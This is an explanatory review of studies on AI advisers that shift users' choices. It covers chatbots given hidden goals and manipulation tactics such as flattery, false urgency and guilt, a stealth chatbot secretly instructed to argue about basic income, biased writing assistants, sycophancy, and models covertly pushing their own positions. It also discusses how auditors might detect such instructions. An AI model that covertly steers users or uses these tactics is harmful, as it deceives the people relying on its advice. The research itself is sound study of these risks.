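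Participants rated each option from 1 to 10, talked with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had the participant's personality profile. Chance assigned each participant to one of three:

- a neutral adviser with instructions to serve the user
- an adviser with a hidden goal, which scored 100 points for moving the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and 0 for the best one
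- an adviser with the same hidden goal and a list of influence tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt

PNAS published the study in September 2026 under a new title. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the published version reports that the hidden goals multiplied the odds of preferring the inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. Preference for that option rose by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and up to 20 for emotional problems.

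The 2025 preprint gives more detail. In the table, the "target" is the harmful option that the two steering advisers promoted, and rating changes are differences between the published averages.

| Scenarios and adviser | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the best option | Change in rating of the best option | Change in rating of the target | Called the adviser helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
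| Purchases, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | +1.0 | +0.2 | 97.5% |
| Purchases, hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | −0.6 | +1.5 | 86.8% |
| Purchases, goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | −1.3 | +1.7 | 78.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | +1.0 | −0.3 | 87.2% |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | −0.2 | +1.4 | 86.5% |
| Emotional, goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | −0.3 | +0.6 | 75.6% |

(The preprint's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the first column's hidden-goal and neutral purchases. The figures here come from its detailed results, where the four possible outcomes add up to 100%.)

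The hidden goal clearly worked, but the 33-point gap in purchases overstates how many people it drew away from the best option. "Moved to a harmful option" includes people who switched from one harmful option to another. The neutral adviser was also instructed to help, so it is not an unaided baseline. In the emotional scenarios, people with the neutral adviser raised their rating of the best option by one point, while those with the hidden-goal adviser lowered it by only 0.2. Most of that gap therefore comes from good advice that the second group did not get. The rise in the target option's rating is better evidence of steering, because the neutral adviser hardly changed that rating.

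Each group had only about 40 people. The preprint's main tests treat a person's three decisions as if three different people had made them, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The effect was still strong in a further model that accounted for each person making several decisions.

### What the taught tactics added

Giving the adviser a list of tactics made no consistent difference. In purchases, the adviser with tactics lowered the rating of the best option more than the adviser with only a hidden goal did, but in the emotional scenarios it raised the target's rating less. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected with groups of 40. Akbulut and colleagues' far larger test on policy questions gave a similar result.

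Sabour and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people. Even their adviser without a list of manipulation methods was told to consider the user's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy before each reply, so it was already set up to manipulate people. A fairer test would give the adviser only a sales target, which is closer to what Greubel and colleagues did.

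The tactics may have made the steering easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of participants whose adviser used the tactics mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the hidden goal and none of those with the neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% did, whichever adviser they had.

Large majorities still called the steering advisers helpful. For the adviser with tactics in purchases, the drop from 97.5% to 78.9% is statistically significant, so the ratings did carry some information about the steering. Satisfaction also fell in the fund experiment, where investors gave the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit. But a bank whose chatbot promoted the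 worse fund to everyone would see only the 3.75, which would look decent without the 4.08 for comparison.

### How far to trust the "best" answer

Arithmetic shows which fund is better, assuming only that investors want more money for themselves. But the comparison is simplified. Real funds also differ in service, tax treatment and convenience, and a customer may have good reasons to pay a higher fee.

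In the purchase scenarios, the best option met the stated needs and budget. One harmful option cost more than the budget allowed, and another started cheap but exceeded it over time through a subscription. These rankings are reasonable if the participant accepts the budget, which belonged to an imaginary person. The third harmful option imitated an online scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and sales only through the supplier's website. The researchers knew this product did not exist, but participants could only suspect it because some new, honest companies look the same.

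The evidence that one option is best is weaker for the emotional scenarios. Sabour and colleagues always treated tackling the problem actively as the best option, and withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself as worse, because research links active coping to better mental health on average. But what works best on average may not be best for a given person after a quarrel, and someone who wants to vent before calling a friend is not obviously making a mistake.

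Participants' ratings suggest that many did not find the answers obvious. Before any advice, they rated the best purchase about 6.4 out of 10 and the option that would later be the target about 5.7. After ten turns with an adviser meant to help them, they still did not rate the best option highest in roughly half of the purchase decisions. Either GPT-4o was a mediocre adviser or some people had sensible reasons to disagree with the researchers. The size of the shift toward the target is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that everyone who shifted was harmed.

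### Where no option is plainly best

A mirrored design can still measure drift when both options are defensible. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used one in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professionals who use data to estimate the effects of policies. Each participant worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. All three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts estimated how an advice programme had affected a fictitious cooperative's farms, then recommended expanding or ending it.

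Along the way, they made four choices on which experts could reasonably disagree, such as how to measure productivity. For each, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was told to argue honestly, never falsify data and concede if the data clearly supported the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reversing the agent's preference therefore changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 points, or an effect of direction of 36 points in the mirrored-design formula. This effect is larger than in the fund experiment, even though the analysts were experts and the agent was honest. One likely reason is that neither option was wrong, so an analyst who checked the agent's argument would have found no reason to reject it. The agent was also doing much of the work, and going along with it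 saved effort.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the coin flip made the agent favour a recommendation, analysts were 17 points more likely to give it, but a difference that large could still be due to chance (p = 0.069). KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager reading their reports would have seen competent reasoning with no sign of where it came from, and could not have called any of the choices a mistake. In this trial, the coin flips kept the agent's preferences balanced across analysts, but an agent in ordinary use may have the same preference every time. If all of an agency's analysts used such an agent, they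 could measure productivity the same way in report after report, and the agency might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

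## Eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued one side

The shoppers, investors and analysts in the earlier experiments spent one session with an adviser, on a decision the researchers had chosen. A company that wanted to shift its users' political views would have months to do it, but few chances to bring up politics. Most people ask chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and they might leave if the answers kept turning to politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much such a company could shift its users' views.

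### A hidden instruction about basic income

The researchers built their own chatbot service and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. A stealth group of 1,422 got a chatbot with a hidden instruction. The other 632 kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

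In a hidden instruction, Velez and colleagues directed the chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every person. The chatbot was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the participant was already talking about something like jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work.

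The direction of the chatbot's argument depended on what each person already thought, so this was not a mirrored design, except for 99 neutral participants whose direction the researchers drew at random. But the researchers scored the control group the same way, by how far people moved away from their earlier view, so the tendency to follow an extreme answer with a milder one affects both groups equally.

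### The drift and its uncertainty

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion (95% interval) | One open conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the side argued, in standard deviations | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

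The effect of the open conversation is consistent with other research. In Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, single conversations moved support by about 20 points on college tuition for illegal immigrants and 14 points on the minimum wage.

Velez and colleagues call the stealth effect statistically significant, but only narrowly. They used a one-sided test, which can detect movement toward the side the chatbot argued but not away from it, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The researchers registered the one-sided test before they collected any outcomes, so they did not choose it to make a weak result significant.

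The study was also too small to detect such an effect reliably. With a standard error of 0.018, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.05 (2.8 standard errors). If the true effect was 0.034, even the one-sided test had only about a 60% chance of finding it.

The stealth chatbot may therefore have had no effect on people, and we can be fairly certain that any effect was small. The top of the interval for its effect, 0.069, is less than a quarter of the lowest plausible effect of the open conversation.

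The 0.034 also combines shifts in opposite directions. The chatbot moved opponents of basic income 0.057 standard deviations toward it and supporters 0.022 away from it. Because there were nearly twice as many supporters, average support in the stealth group hardly changed. A company promoting one policy would instead make the same argument to everyone, including people who already agreed and had less room to move.

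### How many people heard the argument

Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to come across the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, the researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the stealth group.

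The average participant in the stealth group had about 65 conversations, and the chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of them. Some people saw the topic repeatedly, while 40% never saw it. If the mentions had been spread at random, just over one in ten people would have seen none. The share of conversations that mention a topic therefore doesn't reliably show what share of people a hidden instruction will reach.

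A mention was not always an argument for the intended side. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose basic income, it often described the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives the effect among those reached:

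0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The published figure is 0.068, with an interval from 0 to 0.136. The small difference comes from rounding.

As with the bank's adviser, the division is valid only if the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the intended argument. This may not be quite true, since a half-hearted mention could also have influenced people. If every mention counted as hearing the argument, the divisor would be closer to 0.60 and the effect among those reached would be about 0.057. The instruction could have kept very few people from hearing the argument, because the ordinary chatbot made that argument to only about 1% of its users.

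### Why the people it reached moved so little

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the stealth chatbot. Limited reach explains a factor of two, since the chatbot's effect was 0.034 overall and 0.068 among people who heard its argument. Even those people moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation.

The two models behind the service had larger effects when they argued openly. In a separate test with 1,000 people, they shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. But in the stealth conversations, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. They were also asides in answers to questions about other topics.

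The lack of debate probably matters less than the brevity. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Replacing a conversation with a written message therefore loses about a third of the effect, and the gap here is much larger.

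The comparison was less even because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas a stealth participant might have read the last remark weeks before the survey. The effect on those reached was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.087 among people with an opening in the previous seven days. People's own choice of topics determined whether they were in these groups, and the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it is only weak evidence that the remarks' effect faded quickly.

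### Did the effect build up?

Slow influence is worrying mainly because small pushes might accumulate. Velez and colleagues asked the same question about basic income in seven weekly surveys during the treatment period. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, none was statistically significant, and there was no upward trend.

This is weaker evidence against build-up than it seems. For the first five weeks, at most a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic. If each of those people moved by 0.068, the group average would have moved by about 0.02, which is roughly one standard error of a weekly estimate. A shift that small could not have been distinguished from zero in the surveys.

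The researchers also checked whether people who heard more arguments moved further. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the effect on them was no larger. If each persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the effects in the two groups would have differed by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for this study to detect. Even the top third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment is little help in predicting the effect of hearing the same argument every day.

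*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment at the other extreme. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI with a known bias, 300 times in a row. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgments became more biased. The task was trivial, but the result shows that people can adopt an AI's bias when they encounter it at every decision.

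### What the users noticed

Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on feeling biased. Their willingness to recommend it and their willingness to keep using it were each 0.11 standard deviations lower. All four differences were only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Their trust in the service did not fall measurably, and they sent about as many messages as the others. But the researchers paid them to hold ten conversations a week, so their use is a poor test of whether paying customers would leave.

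Hiding the persuasion barely increased its effect for a given amount of suspicion. The open conversation seemed more like an attempt to persuade, by 1.55 standard deviations, but it also persuaded people much more. For each standard deviation of added suspicion, the open conversation produced 0.23 standard deviations of persuasion and the stealth chatbot 0.27. The second ratio is very uncertain, but the pattern resembles the bookshop result, where concealment cut sales and detection by about the same proportion.

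Suspicion may also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when the researchers had warned people that its training data leaned toward the opposing party.

Auditors would have found the hidden instruction more easily than users did. In the stealth group, the chatbot mentioned basic income in 11% of the conversations where it had an opportunity to. An auditor who sent it 100 questions about jobs and taxes could expect around 11 mentions, and far fewer from the unmodified version. But the auditor would have to think of asking about those topics and would need the unmodified version for comparison.

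### How long a shift lasts

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the first, which would have shown whether the effect of the open conversation lasted. They cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. The best evidence on persistence comes from a pilot on the same service.

In a pilot in July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the rest got a balanced account. In that week's survey, people who had heard the one-sided case were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 in the following weeks, and 0.03 after nine weeks, no longer distinguishable from zero. The pilot was not preregistered, but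 it shows the effect fading unusually clearly because every survey had more than 2,300 people.

A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the opposite. Its 53 participants, all young adults in Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four rounds the chatbot tried to change their judgment of the act, and in the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the act again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

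| What the chatbot did | People in the analysis | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts were still there after two weeks. The ratings at that point did not differ significantly from those just after the conversation, though Teng and colleagues say the shifts had grown stronger.

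A more serious problem is that the chatbot's side depended on the first rating. It argued for leniency whenever that rating was above 5 and for strictness whenever it was below 5. When people answer again, with or without a chatbot, low ratings tend to rise and high ratings tend to fall, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, would move ratings in the same directions the chatbot was arguing. It would also most affect the ratings that started furthest from the average of about 6, which were the low ones, and those did move most.

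The neutral conversations do not rule out regression to the mean, because the control ratings in the table mix high and low starting points, whose changes would cancel. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled it out, but a mirrored design would have been more convincing. Until someone runs one, the pilot's fading effect is the better guide, although moral judgments may differ from opinions about social media.

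### Writing assistants that lean one way

A chatbot that helps people write can argue its side from the start, because the user has already chosen to write about the topic. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, as an unaided baseline. The others had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. In a mirrored design, a hidden prompt made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad.

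In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the opposite direction. By the mirrored-design formulas, the effect of the assistant's direction is about 0.2 standard deviations and the effect of having an assistant at all is close to zero.

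Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's suggestions, and about a quarter of participants accepted none at all. Few noticed that the assistant favored one side. Its suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those whose opinion it supported, compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, and his team later tested the same idea on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the two experiments included over 2,500 people, and those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. People who accepted none of its suggestions also shifted, so reading the suggestions may be enough to change someone's views.

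Naaman told Scientific American that the team had tried warning people about the bias both before and after the task, but their attitudes still shifted. Warnings have worked better on tasks with right answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people making medical decisions followed fewer incorrect suggestions when the researchers stressed how often the AI was wrong instead of how often it was right.

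These results count against Velez and colleagues' conclusion that a company would need to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. The writing assistants and the July pilot both had hidden aims, and both moved people several times as far as the stealth chatbot did.

| Experiment | Did users spend time on the topic? | Shift toward the side argued, in standard deviations | When researchers measured it |
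|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth chatbot, everyone assigned to it | 40% never met it | 0.034 | At the end of eight weeks |
| Stealth chatbot, those it reached | A sentence or two at a time | 0.068 | At the end of eight weeks |
| Hidden case for social media, July pilot | Yes, the researchers paid them to | 0.17 | In that week's survey |
| Biased writing assistant, Jakesch and colleagues | Yes, they wrote a post about it | About 0.2 | After the task |
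| Open conversation about basic income | Yes | 0.36 | Immediately |

The rows differ in topic, model and delay, so only the large differences mean much. They suggest that an assistant with a hidden aim can still have a sizeable effect if the user is already thinking about the subject. However, nobody has measured whether the writing assistants' effect outlasts the session, and the pilot suggests that much of it would fade within weeks.

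### How often the topic comes up

Political subjects are rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics or social issues, broadly defined, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used data from April and May, found that politics made up about half a percent of conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

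Political use rose above these averages on Election Day in November, when about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. A hidden instruction in those conversations would reach people who had asked for advice on a question they knew little about, shortly before they voted. The stealth experiment ended five weeks before the election and did not test this situation.

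Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not. This is a fair point about large effects, but an election result would not reveal a hidden instruction that moved 1% of voters, because nobody knows what the result would have been without the instruction. Velez and colleagues needed a control group and more than 2,500 survey answers to get even an uncertain estimate.

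In some respects, the experiment probably understates what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade or choose which sources it cites. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. In other respects, the experiment overstates the risk, because the researchers picked a topic on which people are easily swayed and then added features that brought up that topic.

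The result carries over least well to AI advisers with a single job. The stealth chatbot made brief, unrequested political remarks to only about half of its users. A shopping assistant talks about products in every conversation, and a medical one about treatments, so a tilt in its recommendations could reach nearly everyone who uses it. Those users have also asked what to choose and often decide soon afterwards, so the effect has little time to fade. For such advisers, the 34-point effect of a single session in the bookshop is a better guide to the risk than the 1-point effect of eight weeks of political remarks.

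## Ordinary chatbot advice with no hidden instruction

The chatbots in the bookshop, the fund experiment and the basic-income study favored one side because researchers had instructed them to. Most people use chatbots without such instructions. Audits of chatbot output found that their advice can still favor certain political parties and well-known brands, but the audits did not test whether this changes anyone's choices.

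Uninstructed advice could cause drift in two ways. It may push everyone toward the same side, for example toward saving more. Or it may push each person further toward their existing preference, so that cautious savers become more cautious and bold ones bolder. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is a commonly suspected cause of the second pattern. This pattern can leave the average unchanged, just as the harsher and more lenient pushes on the judge in Dane County nearly cancelled out.

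An evaluator can distinguish sycophancy from a push that moves everyone toward one side by asking people which way they lean, "up" or "down", before they get any advice. The push changes the average decision. Sycophancy, if it reinforces people's initial leanings as feared, widens the gap between those who leaned "up" and those who leaned "down".

### Both pulls in the same answers

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured how much six models favored their own positions and how much they favored the user's when answering 220 questions with no correct answer. They first forced each model to pick a side and treated that choice as its own position. In new conversations, a user who leaned toward one side then asked for help, and two other models scored which side each reply backed and how strongly, from −4 to +4.

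Suppose a model picks cancelling student debt. It scores +3 for cancellation when the user leans that way and −1 when the user leans against it. The average, +1, is the pull toward the model's own side, and half the difference, 2, is the pull toward the user's.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 pushed its own side harder, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. All six models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy, so an audit of politics alone would miss most of this effect.

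The pull was also hard for a user to see. When users presented the question as hypothetical, 46% of replies criticised their position one-sidedly if the model had picked the other side, compared with 16% if it had picked the same side. Of the critical replies, 85% did not mention that the model had a view. The study used one English template for each kind of request and no human decision-makers, so it cannot show which pull has more effect on what people do.

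### Flattering advice that brought people closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this on 1,510 Americans in March 2026. They used 30 decision tasks from economics, such as dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, giving money to a stranger, or estimating a tax bill. Each person did ten tasks and said before each decision which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes and opened with a prewritten message stating the person's leaning.

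The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people leaning up and people leaning down by 0.22 standard deviations (interval 0.15 to 0.29), about a fifth of the gap among people who decided alone. Those leaning up came down by 0.11, and those leaning down went up by 0.10. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because the people who decided alone had also stated their leanings.

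With the more encouraging chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and the gap narrowed by an estimated 0.03, with an interval from 0.10 narrower to 0.04 wider. The extra flattery therefore almost eliminated the narrowing, but it did not leave people measurably further apart than if they had never asked the chatbot.

About a third of the narrowing with the ordinary chatbot came from three tasks that offered only two options. If 90% of the people leaning toward "yes" would choose it anyway, almost any disturbance, even an uninformative one, will lower that share. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with how sure people were of the right option, the narrowing fell to 0.14. The evidence of convergence is still clear, but the headline figure is probably too high.

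In a survey of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related subjects, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the groups apart, and only 10% expected them to converge as much as they did. The survey defined sycophancy and asked about it just before asking for these predictions, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

### Why flattery did not drive people apart

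Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's advice contains useful information and users allow for the flattery. Suppose a chatbot adds 2 points out of 10 to its rating of every plan. A user who expects this subtracts 2 and gets the rating without the flattery. People with opposite leanings then learn much the same thing and move closer together. If a new version adds 3 points but users still subtract 2, they rate their plans 1 point too high. That would explain why the more encouraging chatbot produced less convergence.

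There is fairly good evidence that the groups converged because the chatbot gave people useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The groups also converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts, but not when conversations were longer, so extra time to think is a less likely cause.

The evidence that users discount flattery is weaker. People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, and the others by 0.10. This difference is consistent with people learning from experience to discount praise, but frequent users may instead take a chatbot's facts more seriously. Researchers could test this better by telling a random half of the users how much the chatbot flatters people and measuring whether that half converges more than the other.

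Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models and found that their own chatbot was more sycophantic than nearly three quarters of them. There has been no clear trend toward more sycophancy since 2024. The researchers accept, however, that validation may have stronger effects in politics or personal conflicts, which involve people's identities more than a tax estimate does.

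### When the middle is off-centre

Convergence can itself be a form of drift. Suppose half of a bank's customers plan to put 20% of their savings into shares, the other half plan to put in 60%, and a chatbot moves everyone halfway toward a single figure.

| Figure the advice draws people toward | Cautious customers | Bold customers | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 40% |
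| 40% | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 40% |
| 30% | 25% | 45% | 20 points | 35% |
| 50% | 35% | 55% | 20 points | 45% |

The gap halves each time, but the average stays put only when the advice centres on the customers' own average. In general,

change in the average = share of the distance moved × (common point − original average)

The same advice can therefore be neutral for one population and not for another. At a branch where 80% of customers are cautious, the average plan is 28%, and advice centred on 40% raises that average by 6 points. A chatbot with millions of users could draw many populations toward the same value.

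Across all tasks, the groups converged almost exactly on the midpoint between them. But "up" means more money in shares in one task and a higher tax estimate in another, so opposite drifts in different tasks could cancel out. Results by task type show how this might happen. The changes below are in standard deviations. For two-option tasks, they are changes in people's certainty, not their choices. The last column assumes that half of the people lean each way, which is roughly true of most tasks.

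| Tasks | People leaning up | People leaning down | Change in gap | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Financial | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Moral | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.06 |

In the financial tasks, people leaning up moved more than those leaning down, and the average fell. The interval for the change in the average runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, which is weak evidence because one could have singled out many other types of task. The figure for the moral tasks could easily be due to chance.

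An evaluator should therefore report each decision separately, and give the change in each leaning group and in the gap as well as the average. The evaluator should also report the share of people who cross an important threshold. In the second row of the first table, the average is unchanged, but half of the customers had planned to put more than half of their savings into shares, and now none of them do.

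Whether convergence is good depends on why people differed. If they disagreed about how much tax was owed, moving them toward the right answer helps everyone. But a customer about to retire and one aged 25 have good reasons to hold different amounts in shares, and advice that moves them toward the same amount could harm both.

### Donations that barely moved

The lottery experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* tested whether advice changed the average donation. Out of £97, people gave the malaria charity an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, although people rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human's by 0.91 standard deviations. Such ratings seem to be a poor guide to whether advice changes what people do with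 money.

The experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. Each group had about 140 people, and the interval for the difference in donations between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so ChatGPT's advice may have cut donations by a third or had no effect. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect was about £8, more than a quarter of the average gift. Detecting a £3 difference would have required roughly 1,000 people per group.

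The study could also have missed shifts in opposite directions. Only people with an adviser stated a preference beforehand, so there is no unaided group for comparing how generous and less generous people would have changed their minds on their own.

The experiment also shows that auditing a chatbot's answers to direct questions can mispredict its advice in real conversations. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, which would have led an auditor to predict a strong push toward giving. When it suggested an amount in a real conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers think it adapted to the people it was talking to. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

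### A preference for what already exists

Advice about climate policy has a clearer tilt. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo sent 54,888 prompts to 11 models for *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). Status quo bias is a preference for current arrangements because they are current.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the most controlled part of the study. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, it advised keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each version both as a new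 plan and as an existing one.

In 28,800 answers, six chatbots backed existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. By the mirrored-design formula, the effect of a plan already being in place was 18 points. Some preference for existing plans is reasonable because change has its own drawbacks, and the study does not establish how much preference would be excessive.

This tilt has features of both kinds of drift. It would push everyone living under the same law in the same direction, but it would push people in a country with the opposite law the other way.

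Household advice showed less of the bias. ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. The models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. Such a user may also already own a charger. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the models suggested electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but less often in both countries than people buy them.

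All of these figures describe chatbots' answers, but people have a status quo bias too. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an experiment in which people gave lower ratings to a town layout favouring walking and cycling when it was planned than when it was already in place. A chatbot with a weaker bias than its user's could therefore make the user more open to change. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* suggests that the opposite is more likely, since models facing moral dilemmas preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Nobody has compared models with people on the Waterloo scenarios.

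A chatbot can tilt people's decisions without being instructed to. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries framed the products more positively, but a summary is also quicker to read, which may explain part of the difference.

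To measure drift caused by the status quo tilt, an experimenter could randomly describe a policy as new or existing and randomly let half of the participants consult a chatbot. Suppose 60% of those without a chatbot back the policy when it is described as existing and 45% when it is described as new, a gap of 15 points. If the gap is 25 points among those who consult the chatbot, the advice has added 10 points to the bias people already had.

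## What separates legitimate influence from steering

If a doctor advises every smoker to quit, more of them will quit than would have without her advice. This would show up in a randomized trial as directional drift, but nobody would call it steering. To tell whether a measured drift is steering, an evaluator also has to find out how the advice changed people's decisions and what it led them to choose.

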